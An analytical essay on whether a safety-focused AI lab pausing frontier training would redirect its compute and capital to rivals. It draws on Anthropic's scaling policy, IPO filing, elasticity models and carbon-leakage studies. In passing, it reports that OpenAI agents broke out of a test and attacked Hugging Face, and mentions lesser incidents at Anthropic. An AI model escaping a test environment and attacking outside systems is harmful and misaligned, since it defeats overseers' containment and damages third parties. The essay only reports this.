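# Where compute and capital go if a safety-focused AI lab is constrained

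## What would be redirected, and who says it would be

Anthropic is an American AI company, founded in 2021, that makes the Claude models. It calls itself safety-focused, a description critics dispute. Like its main rivals, OpenAI and Google, it trains frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Training and running them takes compute, meaning chips, data centres and power. Anthropic rents much of its compute from cloud partners that also resell its models. Three of those partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, develop their own models that compete with Claude.

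Many people in the industry believe the redirection argument, which holds that if a safety-focused lab slowed down alone, others would take over the compute and capital it gave up, and the field would move about as fast as before but with less care. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short, partly because of a similar argument.

Suppose Anthropic stopped training new frontier models for one year but kept selling its existing ones. At first, only the training chips would fall idle, while the chips that answer customers' requests would stay busy. That would change as the models aged. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in its latest quarter. Customers who wanted newer models would leave, freeing the chips that had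 served them some months after the training chips. Much of that later capacity might go to the companies that won those customers, because they would need chips to serve them.

### The inputs

Chips already installed in data centres are the fastest to reassign. A new tenant can start using them once the contract allows it and the tenant's software runs on them. Amazon and Google offer chips of their own design (Trainium and TPU, the main alternatives to Nvidia's GPUs), and a developer that has only worked on Nvidia hardware has to adapt its code before it can use them.

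Chips on order can go to another buyer, arrive late or never be made. Anthropic has a good deal of capacity on order. According to its IPO prospectus, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, computing capacity from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all of it has arrived, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Power and sites outlast any generation of chips. A building with a working grid connection keeps most of its value whoever runs the machines inside, so power and sites are the least likely to disappear. They also take the longest to create.

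Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026 and still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to figures Zvi Mowshowitz took from the prospectus for his newsletter thezvi (2026). A pause would not in itself transfer that cash to rivals. But by Yeni Şafak's count, Anthropic has also committed at least $417 billion since late 2025 to renting chips and servers, more than three times its cash, and it owes the money whatever happens to its business. In a year without training, it would keep paying suppliers, some of them competitors, for machines it was not fully using.

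Money that investors have not yet committed is the easiest input to redirect. An investor who decides against Anthropic can invest in OpenAI, buy a chipmaker's shares, or leave the industry.

### The constraints

A constraint here means anything that stops or slows one developer's training or sale of models. This covers quite different events, and where the compute and capital go depends heavily on which of them occurred.

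In a voluntary pause, Anthropic would keep its contracts, staff and money, and could restart whenever it chose. It would need its chips to restart, and because compute is scarce it would have strong reason to keep them, so little capacity might reach anyone else.

The effect of a government order against one company depends on what it forbids. A ban on training leaves sales alone, at least for a while, whereas a ban on sales frees the chips that serve customers and lets research continue, but cuts off the revenue that pays for everything else. Musk drew a similar distinction in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. A developer that did so would have more chips for training.

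When a supplier refuses to serve a developer, it immediately has that capacity available and may have its own model to train. Redirection needs little argument in this case, since the supplier may have refused because it wanted the chips. Anthropic treats a milder form of this as a business risk. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the large cloud providers could favour their competing products over Claude in pricing, placement, integration or access to computing capacity.

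A rule that binds all developers in a jurisdiction would also free compute, perhaps more than constraining a single lab would, but no company under the rule could use it for the forbidden training. Only developers outside the rule's reach, mainly in China, could. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals, argues that even a rule for American companies alone would slow Chinese developers, because they would have weaker American models to draw on. If that is right, it weakens the usual objection that a national rule would let foreign developers pull ahead, though how much depends on how far Chinese progress now rests on American models.

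### The argument in five premises

Spelled out for the case of a single company that stops training, the redirection argument runs like this:

1. The stop frees capacity: Anthropic gives up chips and does not find other work of its own for them.
2. Whoever controls the freed capacity may let it to someone else, and does so.
3. The new user is a rival developer or a cloud partner's in-house model team.
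4. That user spends the capacity on training frontier models.
5. That user is less careful than Anthropic.

Together, the five premises imply that the stop moves some frontier training from a more careful developer to a less careful one, but this no longer follows if any of them is removed.

Anthropic might keep using the chips, either to serve more customers or to do the safety research that a pause is meant to make time for. Its safety research would have to expand greatly to fill them. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work used roughly 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute in one week in July that the company took as a sample. The chips might also sit idle if Anthropic were still paying for them under its contract and the owner could not rent them to anyone else. Otherwise, the owner might rent them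 to a bank, a drug company or a rival lab. The rival might use them all to answer its own customers' questions, or it might train a frontier model as carefully as Anthropic would have, in which case the pause would change little except which company trained the model.

People argue least over the premise about care, and perhaps should argue over it more. Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of conditions for handling dangerous capabilities, and eleven others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. OpenAI is the most likely taker of spare capacity outside the cloud partners. In July 2026 its agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and in September it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds. Anthropic has had incidents of its own, which its chief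 executive calls similar but less severe. One could rank the companies by care on this record, but the gaps between them are hard to measure.

A little arithmetic shows how much the chain asks for. Let K be the compute that Anthropic would have spent on frontier training during the year. Let a be the fraction of K that it really gives up, and r the reallocation share, meaning the fraction of the given-up compute that other users take up. Let d be the part of that which goes to rival developers and in-house teams, and t the part of their share that they spend on frontier training. The extra frontier training done by others is then

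K × a × r × d × t.

If each fraction were 0.8, others would replace about 41 per cent of the training that Anthropic had stopped, compared with about 6 per cent if each were 0.5. These numbers are only illustrations, and the fractions may not be independent, because a severe chip shortage would raise several of them at once.

By the same calculation, if every fraction is 0.8, frontier training across the industry falls by 59 per cent of K, so the pause raises total risk only if the new users' risk per unit of compute is more than about 2.4 times Anthropic's. If every fraction is 0.5, the threshold is 16 times. A somewhat less careful developer would therefore raise total risk only if nearly all the compute reached it and went into training. The model is crude. It treats risk as proportional to training compute, and it leaves out whatever the world loses when a careful developer falls behind,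 which is the loss Anthropic's own case mostly rests on.

### Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The original version, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

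Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed that promise. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all developers held back but any developer that did so alone would lose. The company reasoned that total risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported.

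Neither harm in that passage requires chips to change hands. Rivals can set the pace with the compute they already have, and a paused lab loses its view of the frontier even if its machines stand idle. Anthropic's argument is about relative position. The redirection argument adds the claim that rivals would go faster than they otherwise would because they had gained what the paused lab gave up. The policy does not estimate this effect, and its reasoning does not involve chips or money. It can fairly be cited as a statement of the last premise and of the general worry, but it offers no evidence for the four premises about where capacity goes.

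Anthropic replaced the old promise by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. An appendix on competitors describes two cases in which it would still delay. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Roughly, that means a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed its lead was significant. In the second case, every competitor with such a model can show strong safety measures, and Anthropic would delay until it matched them.

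The first condition means Anthropic promises to stop only when redirection can do the least immediate harm, since a rival with extra chips would still have a gap to close. The promise lapses once the gap closes, for whatever reason. Anthropic has since revised the document, but version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 2026, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

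According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, GovAI largely accepted the reasoning. It agreed that the collective action problem is real, that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and that an honest constraint is better than a promise nobody would keep. The essay also mentions GovAI's warning about the many companies that had modelled their own frameworks on Anthropic's. Dropping the promise may make it easier for other companies to abandon their commitments, a risk that the argument from relative position does not account for.

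### The prospectus

Anthropic made a commercial version of the same argument to investors, writing in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not accept similar limits, as quoted by Yeni Şafak. It also told them that new models increase customers' usage, and so revenue, and that a frontier company must release new models in a steady, overlapping stream, as Wang and Soni reported from a draft. Safety work draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive staff, and the company called the returns on that work unclear.

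Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic will not limit the pace of frontier development on its own. He thought it would accept outside evaluators but that any other measures would have to apply across the industry. He also read the filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this. If he is right, a one-year stop would threaten the company's survival as well as its lead, and a failed company would give up far more capacity than a paused one.

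Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so we can infer from the passage on slower capability gains that Anthropic's lawyers think the risk worth disclosing, but not how large the company expects the effect to be. Like the policy, the passage concerns a lead over competitors. The filing comes closest to describing a redirection of inputs when it warns that cloud providers may favour their own models, but that warning concerns a partner acting against Anthropic when Anthropic has not slowed down.

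### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), arguing that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models. He had been persuaded by AI's growing part in building its own successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees; companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress; and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and unconditionally. The slowdown itself belongs to the later steps, which need other companies and, for some kinds of agreement, government support.

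Amodei was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training. He thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he thought, the models were worth studying, and an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk". On that view, the hypothetical year without training has value if somebody uses it well. His condition was that the slowdown be coordinated, so that developers could do the work without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead.

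The essay mostly discusses redirection between countries. Amodei wrote that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Here his argument does extend to physical inputs. He supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that a slowdown does not let Beijing overtake, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Such export controls try to stop a foreign rival from taking up the capacity, but they don't affect chips that pass from Anthropic to a competitor inside the United States.

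Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The company said in its launch text that its call to slow down applied to models that could fully automate AI research, which it expected developers to be able to train soon, and not to the models available at the time. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish report, discusses the two events together.

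Others in the industry describe the situation in much the same way. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the game theory model in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed a petition for an international framework. Experts cited by Fortune (2026) said that a company slowing alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals. OpenAI had made a related point in June, saying that democratic governments, and "not private companies acting alone", must settle the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. These sources broadly agree that rivals would not stop, but nobody in them estimates how much of a paused lab's compute those rivals would receive.

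### The replies

One reply is that the supply of chips is not fixed. Anthropic is a very large customer, and if it stopped ordering, manufacturers and cloud companies might build less. Published support for this is indirect. When Amodei called for a slower pace and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with him, AI shares fell sharply on Wall Street, according to Dagens PS. Investors evidently expected less spending in total. But they were reacting to the prospect of an industry-wide slowdown, so the fall is weak evidence about a pause by one company, whose rivals would be free to buy more in its place. The International Monetary Fund has described a mechanism that would apply more widely. It fears a "triple whammy" if AI earns less than expected, in which share prices fall, debts become harder to repay and promised revenue never arrives. Yeni Şafak reported this in connection with Anthropic's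 ties to Google and Amazon. Anthropic's suppliers expect income from its commitments, so if a pause led it to default, lenders might finance fewer data centres for everybody.

Another reply is that the freed chips may be used for something other than training frontier models. Demand for ordinary use of AI is large. Malik Ahmed Khan, an equity analyst at Morningstar, said that even a 90 per cent cut in prices would not shrink total spending on AI as long as usage kept growing at its current pace. Open models, which anyone can download and run, handled more than half of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in August 2026, up from 13 per cent in April. Both figures come from Yeni Şafak. A cloud company with spare capacity could rent it to thousands of customers who will never train a frontier model.

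This reply is weaker than it first appears, because compute is partly interchangeable. If a cloud partner moves its customers' work onto the chips that Anthropic gave up, it can free other chips for its own training. The relevant measure is therefore whether total frontier training by others increased, rather than where the freed chips ended up. But compute is not fully interchangeable. Large training runs need many chips in one place with fast links between them, so scattered capacity suitable for serving customers may not help.

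The remaining reply concerns the people who make the argument. Dave Karpf, who often dissects technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares on the strength of a $30 trillion potential market and two profitable quarters. He grants that Amodei's concern is sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself. David Hsu, who studies technology and entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, made a related point about the prospectus in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. He said the company is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

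Karpf was writing about a coordinated slowdown, but his point applies more strongly to the case against pausing unilaterally. Under the redirection argument, a company's responsible course is also its profitable one. Any leading developer could use the argument at any time, and it would justify continuing at every level of danger as long as one less careful rival existed. It could still be true, but Anthropic's endorsement of it should count for little without evidence about contracts, prices and past cases.

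In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he acknowledged that Anthropic's strategy of pulling rivals towards better practices works best when the company leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The second admission deserves more weight because it goes against his interest. If Anthropic's lead does accelerate the field, a year without new Claude models would take some pressure off its rivals. They might feel less need to hurry even with more chips, and that effect has to be weighed against any compute they gained.

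## What supply and demand predict

How much compute rivals would gain from a pause at Anthropic depends first on how the price responds to losing a large buyer. The freed chips lower the price, so other buyers buy more and suppliers produce less. The rest of the compute Anthropic would have used is never built or sits idle.

### The formula

Let Q be total purchases of compute, and let s be the share made by buyers other than Anthropic. The demand elasticity η (eta) is the percentage by which those other buyers increase their purchases when the price falls by one per cent. The supply elasticity ε (epsilon) is the percentage by which suppliers reduce the quantity they supply after the same fall.

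Suppose Anthropic gives up an amount x and the price drops by a fraction p. The other buyers take an extra η × p × sQ, while suppliers withdraw ε × p × Q. The market settles once the two together account for all of x:

x = pQ × (ηs + ε)

Dividing the other buyers' extra purchases by x gives the reallocation share:

R = ηs / (ε + ηs)

Q and p cancel out, so R depends only on how strongly the other buyers respond compared with the suppliers.

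Suppose, purely for illustration, that η = 1 and s = 0.8. An elasticity of one describes a buyer with a fixed compute budget, who gets more compute when the price falls. An s of 0.8 makes Anthropic a fifth of the market. If supply does not respond (ε = 0), R is 0.8/0.8, or 100 per cent. With ε = 0.5 it is 0.8/1.3, about 62 per cent, and with ε = 2 it is 0.8/2.8, about 29 per cent.

The formula is exact only for small withdrawals, and a fifth of the market is not small. Recalculating with elasticities held constant over the whole change gives 64 and 31 per cent instead of 62 and 29, so the error is small. The guess about Anthropic's size also matters little, since raising s to 0.9 only moves the middle figure from 62 to 64 per cent. The result depends mainly on ε and, when ε is above zero, on η.

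### Short-run and long-run supply

For chips already running in a data centre, ε is close to zero. The owner has paid for them, and the remaining costs are mainly electricity and upkeep, so it will rent them out at almost any price above those costs.

However, *Lifespan of AI Chips*, an essay from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, puts chips' useful life at one to three years, because heat and electrical stress damage them and newer chips make them uncompetitive. If two years is right, owners must replace about half their chips each year to maintain their stock, and they can choose not to. Total compute could therefore shrink within a year or two of a fall in price without anyone switching a machine off. But the estimate fits poorly with what cloud companies reported in 2026. Old chips stay in service during a shortage, and Google still had eight-year-old chips fully in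 use.

The supply of new chips adjusts slowly because chipmakers and memory suppliers book factory capacity well ahead. Over several years it becomes much more flexible, since companies can delay factories and power connections or build fewer of them.

Suppliers can also reduce the number of AI chips more quickly by switching to other products, since phones and gaming cards use some of the same factories and memory. Nvidia planned to cut production of some gaming cards by 30 to 40 per cent in 2026 to save memory for AI chips, and it could reverse that if AI chips became less profitable. So ε may be a little above zero even within months.

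The elasticity that applies depends on how long suppliers expect the buyer to stay away. If one customer stops training for a year and says it will return, a memory maker has little reason to cancel a factory planned for 2028. The short-run supply elasticity would therefore apply for almost all of a one-year pause, which makes R high. If everyone believed a ban was permanent, suppliers would start to change what they build, and R would fall year by year.

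### Rationing

The derivation assumes that the price moves until supply and demand match. When suppliers hold the price below that point, buyers queue. If one buyer leaves, the supplier serves the next in line at the same price, so no supplier has a reason to make less. As long as the queue lasts, R is near 100 per cent whatever the elasticities are.

The fullest account of chip markets in early 2026 is *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, a March 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. IFP studied whether selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would leave American customers with fewer chips, and found shortages in all three main inputs to an AI chip. The head of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, had said that demand for its 3-nanometre process was three times its capacity. The three large makers of the fast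 memory that AI chips need had sold out for the year, and one of them, Micron, expected to meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand. TSMC's capacity for the last step, joining processors to memory, was also oversubscribed until at least the middle of the year. IFP called the result "near-total supply inelasticity in 2026".

That phrase is a judgement based on company statements and press reports, and IFP did not estimate an elasticity. The companies it relied on benefit from seeming short of supply. Buyers who expect rationing also tend to order more than they need, so requests for three times capacity probably overstate demand. But if Anthropic accounted for a fifth of those requests and dropped out, the rest would still be 2.4 times capacity, which leaves room for some overstatement. Some customers were also offering TSMC double the usual price, which suggests the usual price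 was well below what buyers would pay.

The best evidence that other buyers will take freed capacity comes from Nvidia. In early March 2026, while waiting for China to approve imports of its H200 chip, Nvidia stopped making the chip and moved the capacity to its new Vera Rubin series for American customers. The Chinese buyers had dropped out for reasons unrelated to price, and Nvidia reassigned their capacity almost at once.

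Rationing was uneven, however. In late 2025 Nvidia held about 700,000 unsold H200s, even though cloud companies had rented out every H200 they ran and the typical rental price had risen that year from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour. One explanation is that buyers lacked places to put the chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in October 2025 that he could have chips in stock with no finished building to plug them into, and the investor Tunguz collected several similar remarks on his blog. If space and power are the bottleneck, another user should quickly take over a chip that Anthropic gives up in a working data centre, while a similar chip still in its box might stay unused for longer.

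Reallocation can also change the total amount of compute. IFP estimates that, if memory supply is fixed, each H200 Nvidia makes for China deprives American customers of newer chips with about 1.7 times its processing power. Conversely, if a buyer gives up capacity reserved for an older design, using it to make newer chips could produce more compute than the buyer gave up, and the reallocation share would then exceed 100 per cent.

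This analysis applies to a particular shortage. According to Tunguz's collection, SK Hynix and Micron expected to start mass production at new memory factories in 2027 at the earliest, and Intel's chief executive expected no relief before 2028. After that, the queue may disappear, and the elasticities would matter again.

### Published elasticities

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the supply elasticity of AI chips, or of other buyers' elasticity of demand for them. The closest figure for demand concerns AI output. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared companies that host the same open model at different prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. A price one per cent higher went with sales of about 1.1 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text developers pay for. They call their estimates, −1.08 and −1.11, preliminary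 because they could not fully rule out that something besides price drove the differences in sales.

Two adjustments to that number suggest that η for serving customers is below one. First, when one host raises its price, many customers move to another host of the same model, so demand across the whole market should respond less to price, as Demirer and colleagues point out. Second, chips are only part of the cost of selling tokens, so a one per cent fall in the price of chips lowers the price of tokens by less than one per cent. The study does not cover training, the use that matters most here. A developer racing to build the best model might buy far more compute if it became cheaper, or might already be buying all it can.

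Energy modellers have used lower values. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) sets the price elasticity of demand for AI computing between −0.2 and −0.7, on the grounds that compute and electricity are a small part of the value of AI services. These values are assumptions, but they serve as a check. With s = 0.8 and ε = 0.5, R is 24 per cent when η is 0.2, 53 per cent when η is 0.7 and 62 per cent when η is one. With ε = 0, R is 100 per cent for all three values of η.

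The closest measurement on the supply side comes from much less powerful hardware. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), a preprint, studied vast.ai, a website where people rent out graphics cards. When miners for a blockchain protocol called Pearl arrived, the share of budget cards in use rose from about 57 to 94 per cent, and the median price rose by 38 per cent. The preprint calls this "near-unit elasticity", but that figure comes from dividing 37 percentage points by 38 per cent. The number of cards rented grew by about 65 per cent, which would make the supply elasticity about 1.7. Owners could respond that strongly because four in ten cards had been idle. In a slack market like this one, a large tenant's departure would mostly leave machines unused. The case is little guide to a market in which every recent chip is busy.

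### Customers who move to rivals

So far the other buyers have responded only to price. But if Anthropic's customers go elsewhere, their new suppliers will need more chips at any price. Let k be this extra demand, as a fraction of the compute that Anthropic gave up. Rivals take up k directly. Only the remaining 1 − k weighs on the price, and a fraction R of that finds new users in the way described above. The whole reallocation share is therefore

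r = k + R(1 − k)

With k = 0.5 and R = 62 per cent, r is 0.5 + 0.31, or 81 per cent.

At the start of a pause k would be small, because the training chips would become available first. How fast it grew would depend on how attached customers are to Claude. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet line mostly drew users away from older Sonnets and had little effect on demand for other companies' models. They also found that more than half of firms in data from Microsoft's cloud used a single model in a given month, and that most of the others used one model for over 90 per cent of their usage. If that loyalty held, many customers would stay on the old Claude through a year without a new one.

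Other evidence in the same study suggests the loyalty is weak. Anthropic's share of OpenRouter's traffic peaked at about half in early 2025, then fell as Google's rose with the release of new Gemini models, and programmers' favourite model changed with nearly every release. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same team, found that usage of a new model rises quickly and settles within weeks. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its users probably switch faster than large companies with long contracts. Three of the later study's four authors also have posts at Amazon or Microsoft, though this gives them no obvious reason to favour either side on this point.

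k could also be negative. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's lead pushes the whole field to move faster. If rivals felt less pressure and cut their own orders by a fifth of what Anthropic gave up, k would be −0.2. With R at 62 per cent, the reallocation share would then fall to 54 per cent.

### The part that goes to frontier training

The reallocation share counts compute put to any use, but the redirection argument holds only if the compute goes into frontier training. If all kinds of buyers respond equally to price, they take up the freed compute in proportion to what they already buy, so the fraction going to frontier training equals its existing share of other buyers' purchases.

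IFP expected inference, the running of finished models, to take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. That leaves about a third for training, only some of it at the frontier, so a third is a generous estimate of the average share of freed compute that would go to frontier training. The share may be higher than a third for chips that Anthropic had used for training. These would include large clusters of recent chips with fast links, which few buyers besides frontier developers need. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) notes that training is concentrated in a few such labs while inference is spread across the economy. It also describes how chips move from training to inference as they age. Anthropic's older chips would be more likely to follow that path, although the market for old chips is a fraction of the size of the market for new ones.

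Rivals need chips to serve the customers who move to them, so the k part of the reallocation almost necessarily goes to inference, at least until the added revenue pays for more training. The table uses the illustrative values η = 1, s = 0.8 and k = 0.5. Its last two columns show what share of the compute Anthropic gave up would go to frontier training elsewhere. The first of these assumes that a third of all reallocated compute goes there, and the second assumes that a third of only the price-driven part does.

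| Supply elasticity ε | Price effect alone (R) | With customers who move (r) | Frontier training: a third of r | Frontier training: a third of the price-driven part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 81% | 27% | 10% |
| 2 | 29% | 64% | 21% | 5% |

Even with supply fixed, at most a third of the frontier training that Anthropic stopped would reappear elsewhere. On the crude assumption that risk is proportional to training compute, rivals would have to be at least three times as dangerous per unit of compute as Anthropic for the pause to raise total risk. If only 10 per cent reappeared, they would have to be nearly ten times as dangerous.

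These figures depend heavily on the fraction of one third. If frontier labs took most of a freed training cluster and used it for training, the first row could approach 100 per cent. Inference and development also overlap more than the table implies, because labs increasingly run finished models to speed up their own research, which IFP lists among the reasons that demand for inference is growing. This compute would advance the frontier without being counted as training.

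### Closing the outlets

A rule that binds every developer in a country changes s, the share of purchases by buyers who are free to take more. To show how, we can split the other buyers' share of 0.8 into 0.27 for frontier training and 0.53 for everything else. With η = 1 and ε = 0.5, other buyers take up 0.27/(0.5 + 0.8), or about 21 per cent, of each unit given up for frontier training.

Now suppose a rule stops three-quarters of that training. An American rule might reach roughly that much if training were distributed like AI compute in general, about 75 per cent of which is in the United States. The share still able to respond falls to about 0.07, and the result becomes 0.07/(0.5 + 0.6), or 6 per cent. With supply fixed, the result falls from 33 to 11 per cent.

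In this case, with ε = 0, all the chips would still be in use, but most would go to serving customers, the largest use still open. A rule for all developers thus works mainly by changing what people do with the compute, and it still works when supply is fixed and closing off buyers one by one would achieve nothing. The total released would be larger than in a pause by Anthropic alone, so 6 per cent of it might still be a sizeable quantity for developers outside the rule. Their access to it would depend on export controls and on whether American cloud companies would rent it to them.

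### Carbon leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When one region cuts its greenhouse gas emissions, increases elsewhere offset part of the cut, an effect called carbon leakage. The leakage ratio is the increase outside the region divided by the cut inside it. This is the reallocation share, with emissions in place of compute. The two main channels of leakage match the two parts of the formula. In the energy channel, the region burns less fuel, so the world price falls and other regions burn more. In the competitiveness channel, factories under the rule lose business to factories outside it, as Anthropic might lose customers.

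*Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 modelling studies. Typical values ran from 5 to 25 per cent, with a mean of 14. A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers schemes in which companies trade permits to emit. It found a mean of 27 per cent across 25 modelling studies, with a range from −8 to 90 per cent. Few of these models produce anything close to the near-total leakage that a chip shortage implies.

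Both reviews found that leakage falls when a rule covers more of the world's emissions, but they disagree on how much. Branger and Quirion estimated that raising coverage from 15 to 71 per cent would cut leakage by about 7 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found a drop of about 4.7 points for every additional tenth of world emissions, or some 27 points over the same range. Which countries join can matter more than how many do. One study they cite estimated that leakage through the competitiveness channel would fall from 28 to 3 per cent if China joined the European Union's efforts. For AI, that suggests a rule's value depends on whether it includes the few other developers able to take over the work.

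Observed leakage looks different from modelled leakage. Chen and colleagues pooled studies of actual schemes and found no statistically significant effect on international trade in goods, perhaps because the European Union gave exposed industries free permits for years. They did find a significant shift of investment towards places outside the schemes, even in China, where the carbon price in the pilot schemes averaged only $5 a tonne. Electricity may be the closest parallel to rented compute, since power plants in one American state can replace output in another over existing lines. Leakage from California's scheme was 45 per cent in one model, well above the average. Studies of actual power generation also suggest leakage, but their pooled estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero.

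The carbon averages also help show how flexible chip supply would have to be for redirection to be modest. The rules in Branger and Quirion's sample covered 35 per cent of world emissions on average, so s was about 0.65. With η = 1, the formula gives their mean of 14 per cent only if ε is about 4, meaning that when prices fall, suppliers cut output four times as sharply as buyers expand their purchases. This is a rough translation, because the models also include the competitiveness channel and much else. Branger and Quirion call the supply elasticity of fossil fuels decisive for the energy channel, but had to leave it out of their analysis because most studies did not report it. The elasticity of chip supply in 2026 was far below 4, and it could approach 4, if at all, only after years in which suppliers expected the lost demand not to return.

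## Anthropic's compute contracts and who controls the chips if it stops

The price calculation assumes that Anthropic's chips return to the market when it stops training. That depends on its contracts, which set how long it must pay, who owns the machines and when either side may leave. The main public source on these contracts is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus. Anthropic published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November.

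### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

Anthropic's largest contracts are take-or-pay, so it must pay for a minimum amount of computing even if it uses less. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* quotes a confidential September draft in which the company wrote, "If our actual spend falls short, we must pay Google the difference." Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* explains that the Amazon contract has a similar clause and that Anthropic can cancel it only if Amazon commits a material breach.

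The table gives the latest amount reported for each supplier. The Indian Express took the figures for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and Fluidstack from the amended prospectus. The Broadcom figure comes from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The Nscale and Lambda figures come from a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. Fluidstack, Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies. The AMD figure and most of the payment terms come from CNA.

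| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | Must Anthropic pay if it uses less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom-related chip leases | $161.2 billion | No date reported | Yes; neither side can cancel without a default |
| Google | $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Yes; it pays the shortfall |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Only until a 90-day notice runs out |
| Amazon | $110 billion | April 2036 | Yes; it pays the shortfall |
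| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | 2033 (Nscale), 2034 (Lambda) | Probably; no individual terms reported |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion | No date reported | No terms reported |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | May 2033 | Yes, unless Microsoft commits a material breach and fails to cure it |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | No date reported | No terms reported |

Between the September draft and the October public filing, Google's minimum rose from $111.1 billion to $114.5 billion and Microsoft's from $31.4 billion to $44.9 billion. The May 2033 end date comes from the draft, so the added spending may run later. SpaceX is the exception among the large suppliers because either side may end that agreement on 90 days' notice, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog.

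### Why the totals differ

Published totals for these commitments rose from $518 billion to $900.9 billion in about six weeks, partly because Anthropic signed more contracts and partly because reporters counted different things.

The $518 billion is the sum of the six contracts with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceX and AMD in the September draft. Anthropic described about 80 per cent of it as non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, and the Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom contracts together make up the same share.

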